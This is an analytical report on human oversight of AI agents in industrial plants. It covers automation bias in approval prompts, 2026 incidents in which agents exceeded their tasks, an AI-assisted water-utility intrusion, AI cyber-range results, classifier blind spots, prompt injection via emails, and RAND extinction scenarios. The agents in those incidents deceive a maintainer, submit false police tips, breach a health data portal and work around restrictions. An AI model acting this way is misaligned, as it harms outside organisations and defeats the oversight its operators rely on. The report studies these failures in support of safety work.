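Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when there is good reason to doubt it. In a related coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

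Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands. The results can be expressed in the terms that safety engineers use for protection layers:

| Check | Commands missed, of 1,053 | Failure probability | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 910 | 0.86 | 1.2 times |
| Classifier | 116 | 0.11 | 9.1 times |
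| Both together (calculated) | 110 | 0.10 | 9.6 times |

The classifier came close to the tenfold reduction that analysts usually credit to an operator, but the testers fell far short of it. Adding a person to the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only 5% of the commands it let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The 5% figure is based on six commands, but it suggests that a command that gets past the classifier is also more likely to get past a person. An owner who multiplied the classifier's failure probability by the person's would therefore overestimate the protection.

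The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habit that led Therac-25 operators to continue past error messages. But part of the drop may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who read least from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The study also had no comparison group that reviewed the same commands from a human colleague, so it shows how often people approve a dangerous request, but not how much of that is due to the request coming from a machine. Evidence from real use is consistent with the study's findings. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly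 asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A control-room operator who knows the plant, and would be standing near the explosion, would probably do better than 13.6%. But the owner has no basis for assuming 90% without a test, and the same method of deliberately inserting bad requests would work in a plant. A reviewer who misses one bad request in ten would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so a run of 29 catches is reasonable evidence that the reviewer misses fewer than one in ten. At one test request a week, the run would take about seven months.

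### Agents that went outside their tasks in 2026

During 2026, AI developers and testers disclosed cases in which agents took actions on real systems that nobody had asked for. None of the cases described here involved physical machinery. They are useful mainly as evidence of how long an unplanned action can go unnoticed.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran agents through a cyber security exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects.

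AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert, on 28 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days before anyone responded. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because the institute had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. The test conditions made such behaviour more likely, so the same rate should not be expected in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and in some runs faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete by legitimate means.

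Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a wider review published in October, includes cases in which agents ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms and reached restricted data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that the agent worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

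In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

In a more serious breach on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff there saw the message a day later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal records. Australia's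 prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

| Case | Until the tester or developer noticed | Until the affected organisation knew | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI exercise | Up to 3 days | Not given | Maintainer refused the harmful code |
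| Police tip | Not given | 81 days | Marked as spam |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | 84 days | Non-public data retrieved |
| Anthropic test, January 2026 | About 7 months | Not given | Unauthorised access to an outside system |

The last case comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its agents' work and found three such incidents. In August, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.

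Delays of this length would make a human checkpoint useless in most plants. Even at Oldsmar, the water would have reached customers within 36 hours, and AISI's agents may have gone unnoticed for twice that long. But a plant that measures its tank levels and pressures would probably detect some physical effects sooner than a website owner would notice a false form.

### Before, during and after

A person can check an agent's action before, during or after it happens. Each of these options does well on some of the four tests for a human checkpoint and badly on others. The tests are independent information, enough time, the power to stop the effect, and no shared cause of failure.

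Requiring approval before an action gives a person the most power, because the agent can't act until they agree. It usually also gives them time to decide, unless the physical process keeps running while the agent waits. The main weakness is that the reviewer may have only the agent's account of the plant.

The software maintainer in the AISI case was in a much better position than the testers because they knew the project, had no part in the agent's task and could block the change by not accepting it. This is only one success, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Still, it suggests that approval works better when it belongs to someone responsible for the equipment rather than to the person who wants the agent to finish.

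Anthropic designed its classifier to receive the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the explanations. An operator could follow the same principle by checking the gauges before reading the agent's reason for opening a valve.

Monitoring during an action suits people who know the agent well. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent work and interrupting when needed. Anthropic did not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments, and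 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

This approach fails when an action takes effect before the person watching can respond. Software can sometimes respond in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check the company now runs on its own tests, which blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is safe in a test, but in a plant a conventional controller would have to take over at the same moment.

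Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards allows plenty of time and the best information, because investigators can compare the agent's record with what happened, but there can be too many records for people to read. After missing the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for a closer look. Claude read these because there were too many for any team of people, but it may share blind spots with the models it was reviewing. Even a thorough review can limit the harm from an action it finds only if someone can still undo the effect.

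### What can be undone

Police could delete the false tip, but nobody can undo an agent's retrieval of Medicare data. A quick response doesn't always help either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a harmful software package from one of Anthropic's tests was online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

Most agent actions are easier to reverse. Anthropic's autonomy study covered 998,481 actions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these judgements and, Anthropic found, often reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below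 73%.

The 0.8% figure is weak evidence about machinery. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test work before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails. Anthropic also assessed each action separately, so it would have missed a series of reversible steps that together did lasting damage. One of the riskier groups of actions involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, though Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were simulated.

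In a plant, an operator can reverse nearly any command but often can't reverse its effect. Closing a valve doesn't recover the gas that escaped while it was open. A tank's rising level can be reversed only until the tank overflows, and a reactor's rising temperature only until the vessel bursts. An owner should therefore judge reversibility by the physical effect and how long it takes to become permanent. A daily review suits a command whose effect can be undone for 24 hours, but a command whose effect becomes permanent after 30 seconds has to be checked before it runs.

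### Approving only what can't be undone

The time approvals take is a good argument for asking people to approve only rare, irreversible actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes two minutes, approving everything would take 33 hours a day. If only 0.8% of actions need approval, reviews take 16 minutes a day, and the reviewer has time to check a second gauge. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, gives similar advice in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. It recommends keeping human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

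Anthropic goes further and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so such rules would cost it money, but the test with planted commands supports its view. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Selective approval depends on someone, or some software, sorting the actions correctly in advance:

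share of harmful actions stopped = share sent for approval × share of those the reviewer stops

The earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If software with the same miss rate chose which actions to send to a reviewer, and the reviewer stopped 90% of the harmful ones, together they would stop about 75% of harmful actions, far more than 13.6%. A perfect reviewer would raise the figure only to 83%, because the software would not send the other 17% for review.

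Sending more actions for approval catches more of the harmful ones but brings back the original problem of reviewers approving out of habit. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, which errs on the side of caution, missed 6.6% of unwanted actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. If an agent took 1,000 harmless actions a day, the reviewer would get 85 unnecessary requests a day with the first stage alone and four with both. After a few weeks of 85 a day, the reviewer might well be approving out of habit again.

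In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as risky but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion. Similarly, an operator who tells an agent to "get the level down" may not have made clear which valve it may open.

Rules written by hand also leave gaps. Before Claude sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The list was written with irreversible actions in mind but missed this one. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

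A safer rule is to require approval for every action that isn't on a permitted list. This is hard on the open web, where an agent may often meet new kinds of forms. It is easier in a plant, which has a fixed number of valves and pumps, and whose safety file should already list the serious accidents that could happen. Owners can also set the range within which the agent may change each setpoint without approval.

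Even a complete list of commands would not be enough to determine when an agent needs approval, because the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the state of the plant. Starting a pump is routine if its inlet valve is open but may wreck the pump if the valve is shut. The software that determines when to ask a person for approval therefore needs the valve's position, which should come from a sensor rather than from the agent.

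## Monterrey 2026: an intruder's AI agent looks for the control system

Approval prompts and lists of permitted actions restrain only the owner's agent. In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used commercial AI models for much of the technical work. One model identified a system linked to the utility's industrial equipment and tried to get into it. Every attempt failed, and investigators found no sign that the intruder had reached the equipment.

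### What the model found

The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unknown intruder stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered much of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to help with the water utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly software that AI had written for the intruder, and published its findings in May.

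According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and do most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the results. The intruder asked Claude to survey the office network, without mentioning industrial systems. Within hours, Claude identified one server as a gateway to the industrial systems and rated it an important target.

Claude stayed within its task, unlike agents in AISI's cyber security exercise, because the intruder it was working for wanted to know what was valuable on the network. It supplied knowledge that the intruder seemed to lack. Dragos found no sign that the intruder understood industrial systems or had set out to attack one, and without Claude, such a person might well have ignored the server.

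The model recommended trying to get into the control system and then made the attempts itself, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). The system's access controls blocked the attempts and did not depend on anyone at the utility watching.

Dragos found no new methods of attacking industrial equipment. The AI models applied well-known methods quickly and cut the time needed to write attack software from days or weeks to hours. Dragos concludes that owners need more security monitoring, which it sells. But it also warns against exaggerating what AI can do to infrastructure, and that warning is harder to explain by commercial interest.

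### The specialist an attacker used to need

People who break into office networks usually know about office computers. To do serious harm at a plant, they have also needed a specialist who can recognise a controller, knows how it behaves and understands the process well enough to tell which change would be dangerous. Intruders have depended on this specialist to cause physical effects, much as a planner depends on an operator to run a pump. Such specialists are scarce and expensive, and some would refuse to help with something that might kill people.

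The shortage of specialists has protected plants, but plant owners can't control, test or restore it. It would not appear as a layer in a layer of protection analysis, because it is implicit in the estimate of how often attacks happen. That estimate can become wrong even if nothing changes at the plant.

The shortage of expertise has probably done more to prevent attacks that could kill many people than to prevent simpler ones, because defeating a safety system is much harder than opening a valve. The group that opened the valve at Bremanger was unsophisticated. US prosecutors blame a programmer at a state research institute for the attack on Petro Rabigh's safety system, and even there the intruders made errors that shut the plant down.

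A simple calculation shows how AI could change the number of break-ins without making any single attempt more likely to succeed:

entries to control systems per year = intrusions into plants' office networks × share that try the control system × share of those that get in

Suppose intruders break into 200 office networks a year, 5% of them try to get into the control system, and one attempt in ten succeeds. They would get into one control system a year. If AI points out the control system to every intruder and half of them try it, they would get into ten. To get back to one, owners would have to cut the success rate from one in ten to one in a hundred. These numbers are invented, and a single case like Monterrey isn't enough to estimate the real ones.

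Less expert attackers may also do unintended damage that a specialist trying to stay hidden would know how to avoid. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) points out that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt it.

### How far AI models get in tests

AISI tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "Cooling Tower", requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computing, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* draws no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial systems.

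In May, a newer version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But AISI had reported only about a month earlier that no model had completed the range, and it took an update, not a new generation of models, to change that.

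Booz Allen's laboratory tests, published in October, went further because the models moved real equipment. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when blocked. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, Townsend reports. Bridges and colleagues advise allowing operators only half the available time. Applied to security staff, that rule would leave about eight minutes to notice the intruder and cut the connection. Staff would have longer to prevent physical harm, because causing it would take further steps after reaching the network.

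AI did less well without help in a test by Forescout, another security company. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* reports that Forescout's researchers used Claude to help develop an attack on an industrial controller and still had to give it significant guidance. They also accidentally destroyed some hardware. The result is compatible with Booz Allen's, because finding a way through a network and developing an attack on a particular device are different jobs. It suggests AI may replace an attacker's specialist at some stages sooner than at others.

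The company Frenos studied only planning. It gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and had them make 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time, and the best American model that anyone can download succeeded 5% of the time, Sabin reports. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check what made the difference. An attacker can choose the best model, so the 90% rate is a better measure of the danger than an average would be, although even a complete plan can fail at the first step.

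The newest result is from 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. The test used an office network rather than an industrial one, but it is relevant here because Mythos Preview got stuck in office computing in April. That part of the route to a control system is probably a much smaller obstacle now.

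AISI ran the December test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and the public versions may refuse such work. Such safeguards are weaker in models that anyone can download and modify. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the same lag would put a downloadable equivalent between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether downloadable models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

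### What the tests leave out

The AISI ranges had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The models also started with access to the network, and in the December test a set-up error gave them more access than AISI had intended. A real intruder who trips an alarm may lose their access and have to start again, so success rates could be far lower at a well-defended plant.

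They could also be too low for a badly defended one. AISI limited how much computing the models could use on its ranges and expects they would do better with more. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up and thinks better tools would have helped its models. Many small utilities have nobody watching their networks at night, so a test without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

A bigger gap lies between reaching a controller and causing lasting harm. An intruder who can move a valve still has to push the process outside its safe limits and keep it there while alarms sound, the safety system acts and staff respond. If the safety system and the relief valve failed independently in the earlier reactor example, an intruder who controlled everything else would cause an explosion only about once in 10,000 attempts. At a waterworks, the size of a pump or pipe may limit the harm further.

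No published result shows an AI model defeating all of those layers at a realistic plant. This is only weakly reassuring, because few testers have tried it and a laboratory can't easily include a full-size reactor. The tests show AI replacing the expertise needed to reach equipment, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can replace the expertise needed to turn that access into a disaster.

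### What US agencies have confirmed and what they fear

US agencies issued three main warnings in 2026 about attacks of this kind. In April, the FBI and six partner agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and a July update added important details. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory published in August, did not identify the attackers. On 5 December, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), where "super intelligence" means AI. The FBI uses the term because of a Trump administration executive order, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

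| Warning | What the agencies say has happened | What they fear | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, updated July | Disrupted controllers and false data on operators' screens; lost operations and money in a few cases | Unsafe conditions that operators don't know about | None mentioned |
| August | Reconnaissance and development of attack tools | Stopped processes, damaged equipment, safety incidents | Writing attack software |
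| December | Intrusions and data theft, with several critical sectors among the targets | More attacks that are largely automated | Automating several stages of an intrusion |

The warning that doesn't mention AI therefore describes the most serious confirmed effects. According to the July update, intruders disabled shutdown and alarm functions in some controllers, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being alerted. At one site, they overrode instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies report no injuries.

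An operator who relies on those screens and alarms is as badly informed as the supervisors at Buncefield were. These attacks show that human attackers could already get past the operator, so AI adds to an existing problem. In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, attackers linked to Iran compromised at least 75 devices.

Attackers targeted over 100 US water systems in July 2026 alone, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Some residents were told to boil their water, and some utilities had to switch to manual operation. State officials told McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, that more than 30 of the targeted systems were in Minnesota. Reports point to an Iranian group, but attribution is uncertain. The switch to manual operation is a confirmed disruption, but it is also evidence that those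 utilities still had a fallback.

In their August warning, the agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to develop working attack software for industrial systems. They think the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. The attackers are targeting some safety controllers, which makes the preparation more worrying than if they were targeting only ordinary pumps.

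Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that reconnaissance is the first half of such an operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". The July update supports this for disruption, since attackers who reached controllers went on to disable alarms. Proctor's claim is less convincing for lasting damage at a plant with separate safety equipment, because attackers would also have to defeat that equipment.

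The FBI's December warning describes campaigns since at least October that run from reconnaissance to data theft, and it mentions no physical effects. According to Skinner, CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure organisations. That description would cover an attack on a power company's customer database, which would not threaten the electricity supply. But the Monterrey intrusion also began in office systems, before the AI agent looked for the control system.

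### What ordinary defences can stop

The agencies' advice is mostly familiar, and the most important part is to keep controllers off the public internet. An AI model can search for exposed controllers faster than a person can, but it can't send a command to one that isn't connected. The FBI also tells owners of one make of controller to leave its physical mode switch in the "Run" position, a precaution staff at Petro Rabigh had neglected.

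Some owners don't know that their controllers are exposed to the internet. The NSA and its partners warn that a contractor may have set up remote access without the owner realising. Staff who say that nothing is connected may therefore be honestly mistaken. Listing every controller and checking the list against what is visible from the internet would be more reliable than asking them.

The intruder in Monterrey started inside the office network, so taking controllers off the internet would not have been enough. Access controls on the link between the office and industrial networks blocked the intruder. NSA and its partners recommend separating the two networks and, where suitable, using one-way gateways. Like the mode switch, a one-way gateway protects the plant however skilled the attacker is, so it remains equally useful even when AI makes skill easier to obtain.

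These measures would probably stop most of the attacks that the agencies describe, since the April and August advisories mainly concern controllers that were exposed or poorly protected. Dragos agrees that the measures are still necessary but thinks prevention alone will become less effective, so owners also need to detect intruders who get through. For example, using the invented figures above, a barrier that stops nine in ten attempts will let through ten times as many intruders if attempts become ten times as common.

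People may detect an intrusion too slowly. The FBI recommends that organisations isolate affected systems and cancel stolen credentials automatically, and have security staff review the action afterwards. A needless disconnection wastes an hour of somebody's work on an office network, but in a plant it could leave operators without a view of the process or stop a pump that has to keep running. An owner can safely automate the cut between the office and the plant only if the plant can run without the office, which regular drills would test. The Polish wind and solar farms kept running without their remote links.

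The FBI says that if an organisation's own AI tools read material from outside, such as emails or invoices, they should be unable to change system settings without human validation, because attackers can hide instructions in that material. At a water company, this would cover an agent that reads suppliers' messages and also adjusts the pumps. But the testers in Anthropic's study rarely stopped a planted command, so the company would do better to give those two jobs to separate systems. A message from outside then couldn't reach the pumps even if the reviewer approved everything.

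## From one plant to a catastrophe: speed, scale and recovery

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected far more people than any of the earlier incidents, though neither an attacker nor an AI agent caused it. The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* reports that Damian Cortinas, board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said nothing in its findings pointed to a cyberattack. The blackout shows how quickly a failure can spread beyond one site and what a region needs to recover.

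### Twenty-seven seconds

The Iberian blackout left more than 50 million people without electricity. A panel of 49 experts spent months reconstructing it, and their briefing, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57. The system had collapsed completely 27 seconds later, at 12:33:24, according to ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes a collapse in less than 90 seconds, which includes about a minute of rising voltage before the first loss.

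The grid had too much reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no useful work but raises the voltage. Power plants can absorb some of it. When the voltage rose too high, plants disconnected to protect their equipment and stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Just over 2.5 gigawatts of generation disconnected in this way, about 8% of the 31.5 gigawatts of demand that then lost supply.

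Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that same voltage. This left almost no margin between normal operation and a mass disconnection. According to Digital Substation, at least ten of the disconnections broke the rules.

Automatic protection acted within seconds. Equipment in Spain and Portugal cut off some customers, as designed, but this corrects a shortage of generation and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Other equipment disconnected the lines to France, which kept the blackout from spreading across Europe, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

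### What people did before and after

Grid operators in Spain had shunt reactors that might have helped. These coils absorb reactive power, and operators connected them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when swings in the grid had pulled the voltage down, and did not have time to reconnect them. Ninety seconds is far too short for an analyst to count the operators as a protection layer. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically, which requires only a conventional controller that responds to the measured voltage.

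The operators had more time to act earlier, but little reason to. They had calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still within its normal range. Calculations that morning had shown the grid could survive the loss of any single component, but they did not cover many plants disconnecting for the same reason. Operators also could not see the output of small solar installations, many of which were about to disconnect too.

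Decisions made long before that day mattered more. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had not planned with the "necessary caution" to have enough conventional power stations running, according to DW. She also blamed power station operators for failing to absorb the excess voltage. If regulators count as part of the government, it shares some responsibility. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that Red Eléctrica had already asked for rules requiring renewable plants to help control voltage, and was waiting for approval.

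The recovery depended on people. Crews energised a line from France at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco at 13:04. Several hydroelectric plants in Spain began a black start, which means starting without outside power. Black starts failed in several Spanish regions, so staff had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. In Portugal, two plants succeeded only after earlier attempts had failed, the second plant nearly five hours after the collapse.

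Portugal's transmission grid was working again at 00:22, after almost 12 hours, and Spain's at about 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. Recovery would have been faster if telephone systems at some distribution companies and power plants had kept working. The panel wants these organisations to have at least 24 hours of independent communications and to practise restoration together at least every three years.

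### How far it was from a catastrophe

The blackout was wide enough to count as catastrophic under the definition used by NIAC, the US infrastructure council, but it lasted less than a day rather than weeks or months.

Officials reported eight deaths from the blackout, but the full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 more deaths than expected in Spain that day and over the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal. It also found none in Spain over the whole week, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

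Mild weather probably saved lives in Spain. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an increase of about 11% in deaths over the three days after a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, compared with 2.4% in Spain. An 11% increase in Spain would have meant about 770 extra deaths, close to the 1,000 needed for the top score in an earlier UK risk register. The typhoon may have caused some of Tokyo's deaths directly, so this figure is only a rough guide to the death toll of a blackout in bad weather.

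None of these incidents combined widespread failure with lasting damage. The explosion at Buncefield destroyed equipment at a single depot. The attackers in Poland damaged equipment at many sites, but the power stayed on. In Spain and Portugal the power failed almost everywhere, but enough equipment still worked for staff to restart the grid overnight. A catastrophe would need a failure that widespread, with more damage than the available spare parts and repair crews could fix.

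A widespread failure can also prevent recovery by removing outside help. Staff in Spain had power from France within minutes because the rest of Europe was unaffected. If the neighbouring grids had failed too, recovery would have depended entirely on black starts, several of which did not work.

### Ten sites and one shared check

Suppose a company runs ten similar chemical plants, and a planning system sends all of them the same dangerous command. Staff at each plant check every command and miss one in ten dangerous ones. If each plant's staff work independently of the others, the chance that all ten plants carry out the command is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion.

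The company then replaces the local staff with a single AI agent that checks commands for every plant. If the agent also misses one bad command in ten, each one it misses gets through at every plant. The average damage is still one plant per bad command, but now nine in ten bad commands do no damage and the tenth damages every plant.

| Who checks the command | Average plants damaged | Chance of any damage | Chance that five or more are damaged | Chance that all ten are damaged |
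|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staff, each missing 1 in 10 | 1 | 65% | About 1 in 600 | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared agent, missing 1 in 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| One shared agent, missing 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even an agent ten times better than the staff makes the worst case 100 million times more likely. This is the problem of common-cause failure, extended from one plant to many.

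The 1 in 10 billion figure is unrealistic, however, because staff at different plants are never fully independent. They may have learned from the same manual or attended the same course. If just 1% of their misses have a cause that affects all ten plants, the chance of losing every plant rises to about 1 in 1,000. The better agent is then only ten times more likely than the staff to fail everywhere, and an agent that missed one command in 1,000 would match them. The comparison therefore depends on how often staff at different plants miss for the same reason, which few owners are likely to have measured.

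A shared agent also gives the company less warning that its planning system is faulty. With separate staff, about two bad commands in three damage at least one plant, so the company learns of the fault early. With the better agent, 99 bad commands in 100 do no damage, and the company may conclude that it no longer needs spare parts or repair crews. Reviewing the agent's records could reveal the rejected commands.

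### When repairs have to wait

Average damage stays the same only if ten broken plants take no longer to repair than one. Suppose each repair takes a crew one week and the region has two crews. A single broken plant is back in a week, but if ten break at once, the last two are out of service for five weeks. Together the ten plants lose 30 plant-weeks, three times the 10 they would lose if each had its own crew.

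With this limit, separate staff cause an average loss of about 1.1 plant-weeks per bad command, and the equally accurate shared agent causes 3. The better agent still has the lowest average, at 0.3, so an owner who cares only about the average would choose it. A government planning for a region that couldn't cope with losing all ten plants for a month might reasonably object to that choice.

The company can keep much of the agent's benefit by sending each command to one plant first and watching the results before sending it to the others. A missed error would then damage one plant instead of ten. This works only if the harm appears during the wait, so a week's delay would not reveal that a setting slowly corrodes a pipe. It also doesn't suit an emergency in which the command has to reach every plant at once.

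Using different agents at different plants helps only if they make different mistakes. Two products from different companies may run on the same AI model. In Spain, plants with different owners disconnected together because they all responded to the same rise in voltage.

### RAND on extinction and on robots

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry that people could cause a catastrophe by using very powerful AI as a weapon or by losing control of it. RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published two analyses in 2025 that are relevant to both risks.

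Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who led the first analysis, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They examined three widely discussed dangers and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They could not rule out extinction, but concluded that it would be "immensely challenging" for an AI to cause and could not happen by accident.

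According to the team, an AI would need to:

- have the objective of causing extinction
- control the key physical systems that create the threat
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep going without people to support it

The team argues that the attempt would fail if any one of these four requirements were not met. But an AI capable enough to meet one would probably be better placed to meet the others, so the combination may be more likely than it looks. To use invented figures, if each requirement had a 10% chance of being met and they were independent, all four would be met once in 10,000 times. If meeting one raised the chance of each of the rest to 50%, all four would be met about once in 80 times. Vermeer is sceptical that such forecasts are useful to policymakers.

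The analysis also concerns extinction, a much higher bar than catastrophe. An event that killed one person in a thousand worldwide, about 8 million people, would still count as a failed attempt at extinction. Most of the four requirements are unnecessary for a catastrophe. An AI agent could cause one by mistake, without a hostile objective, and it wouldn't need to outlast the people who maintain it. It would need control over enough physical equipment to do more damage than people could repair in time.

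*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers what might happen if very capable AI could operate millions of mobile robots with dexterous hands. Many of those robots could share a weakness, which might let an attacker, or an AI acting on its own, take over a large number at once instead of hijacking them one by one.

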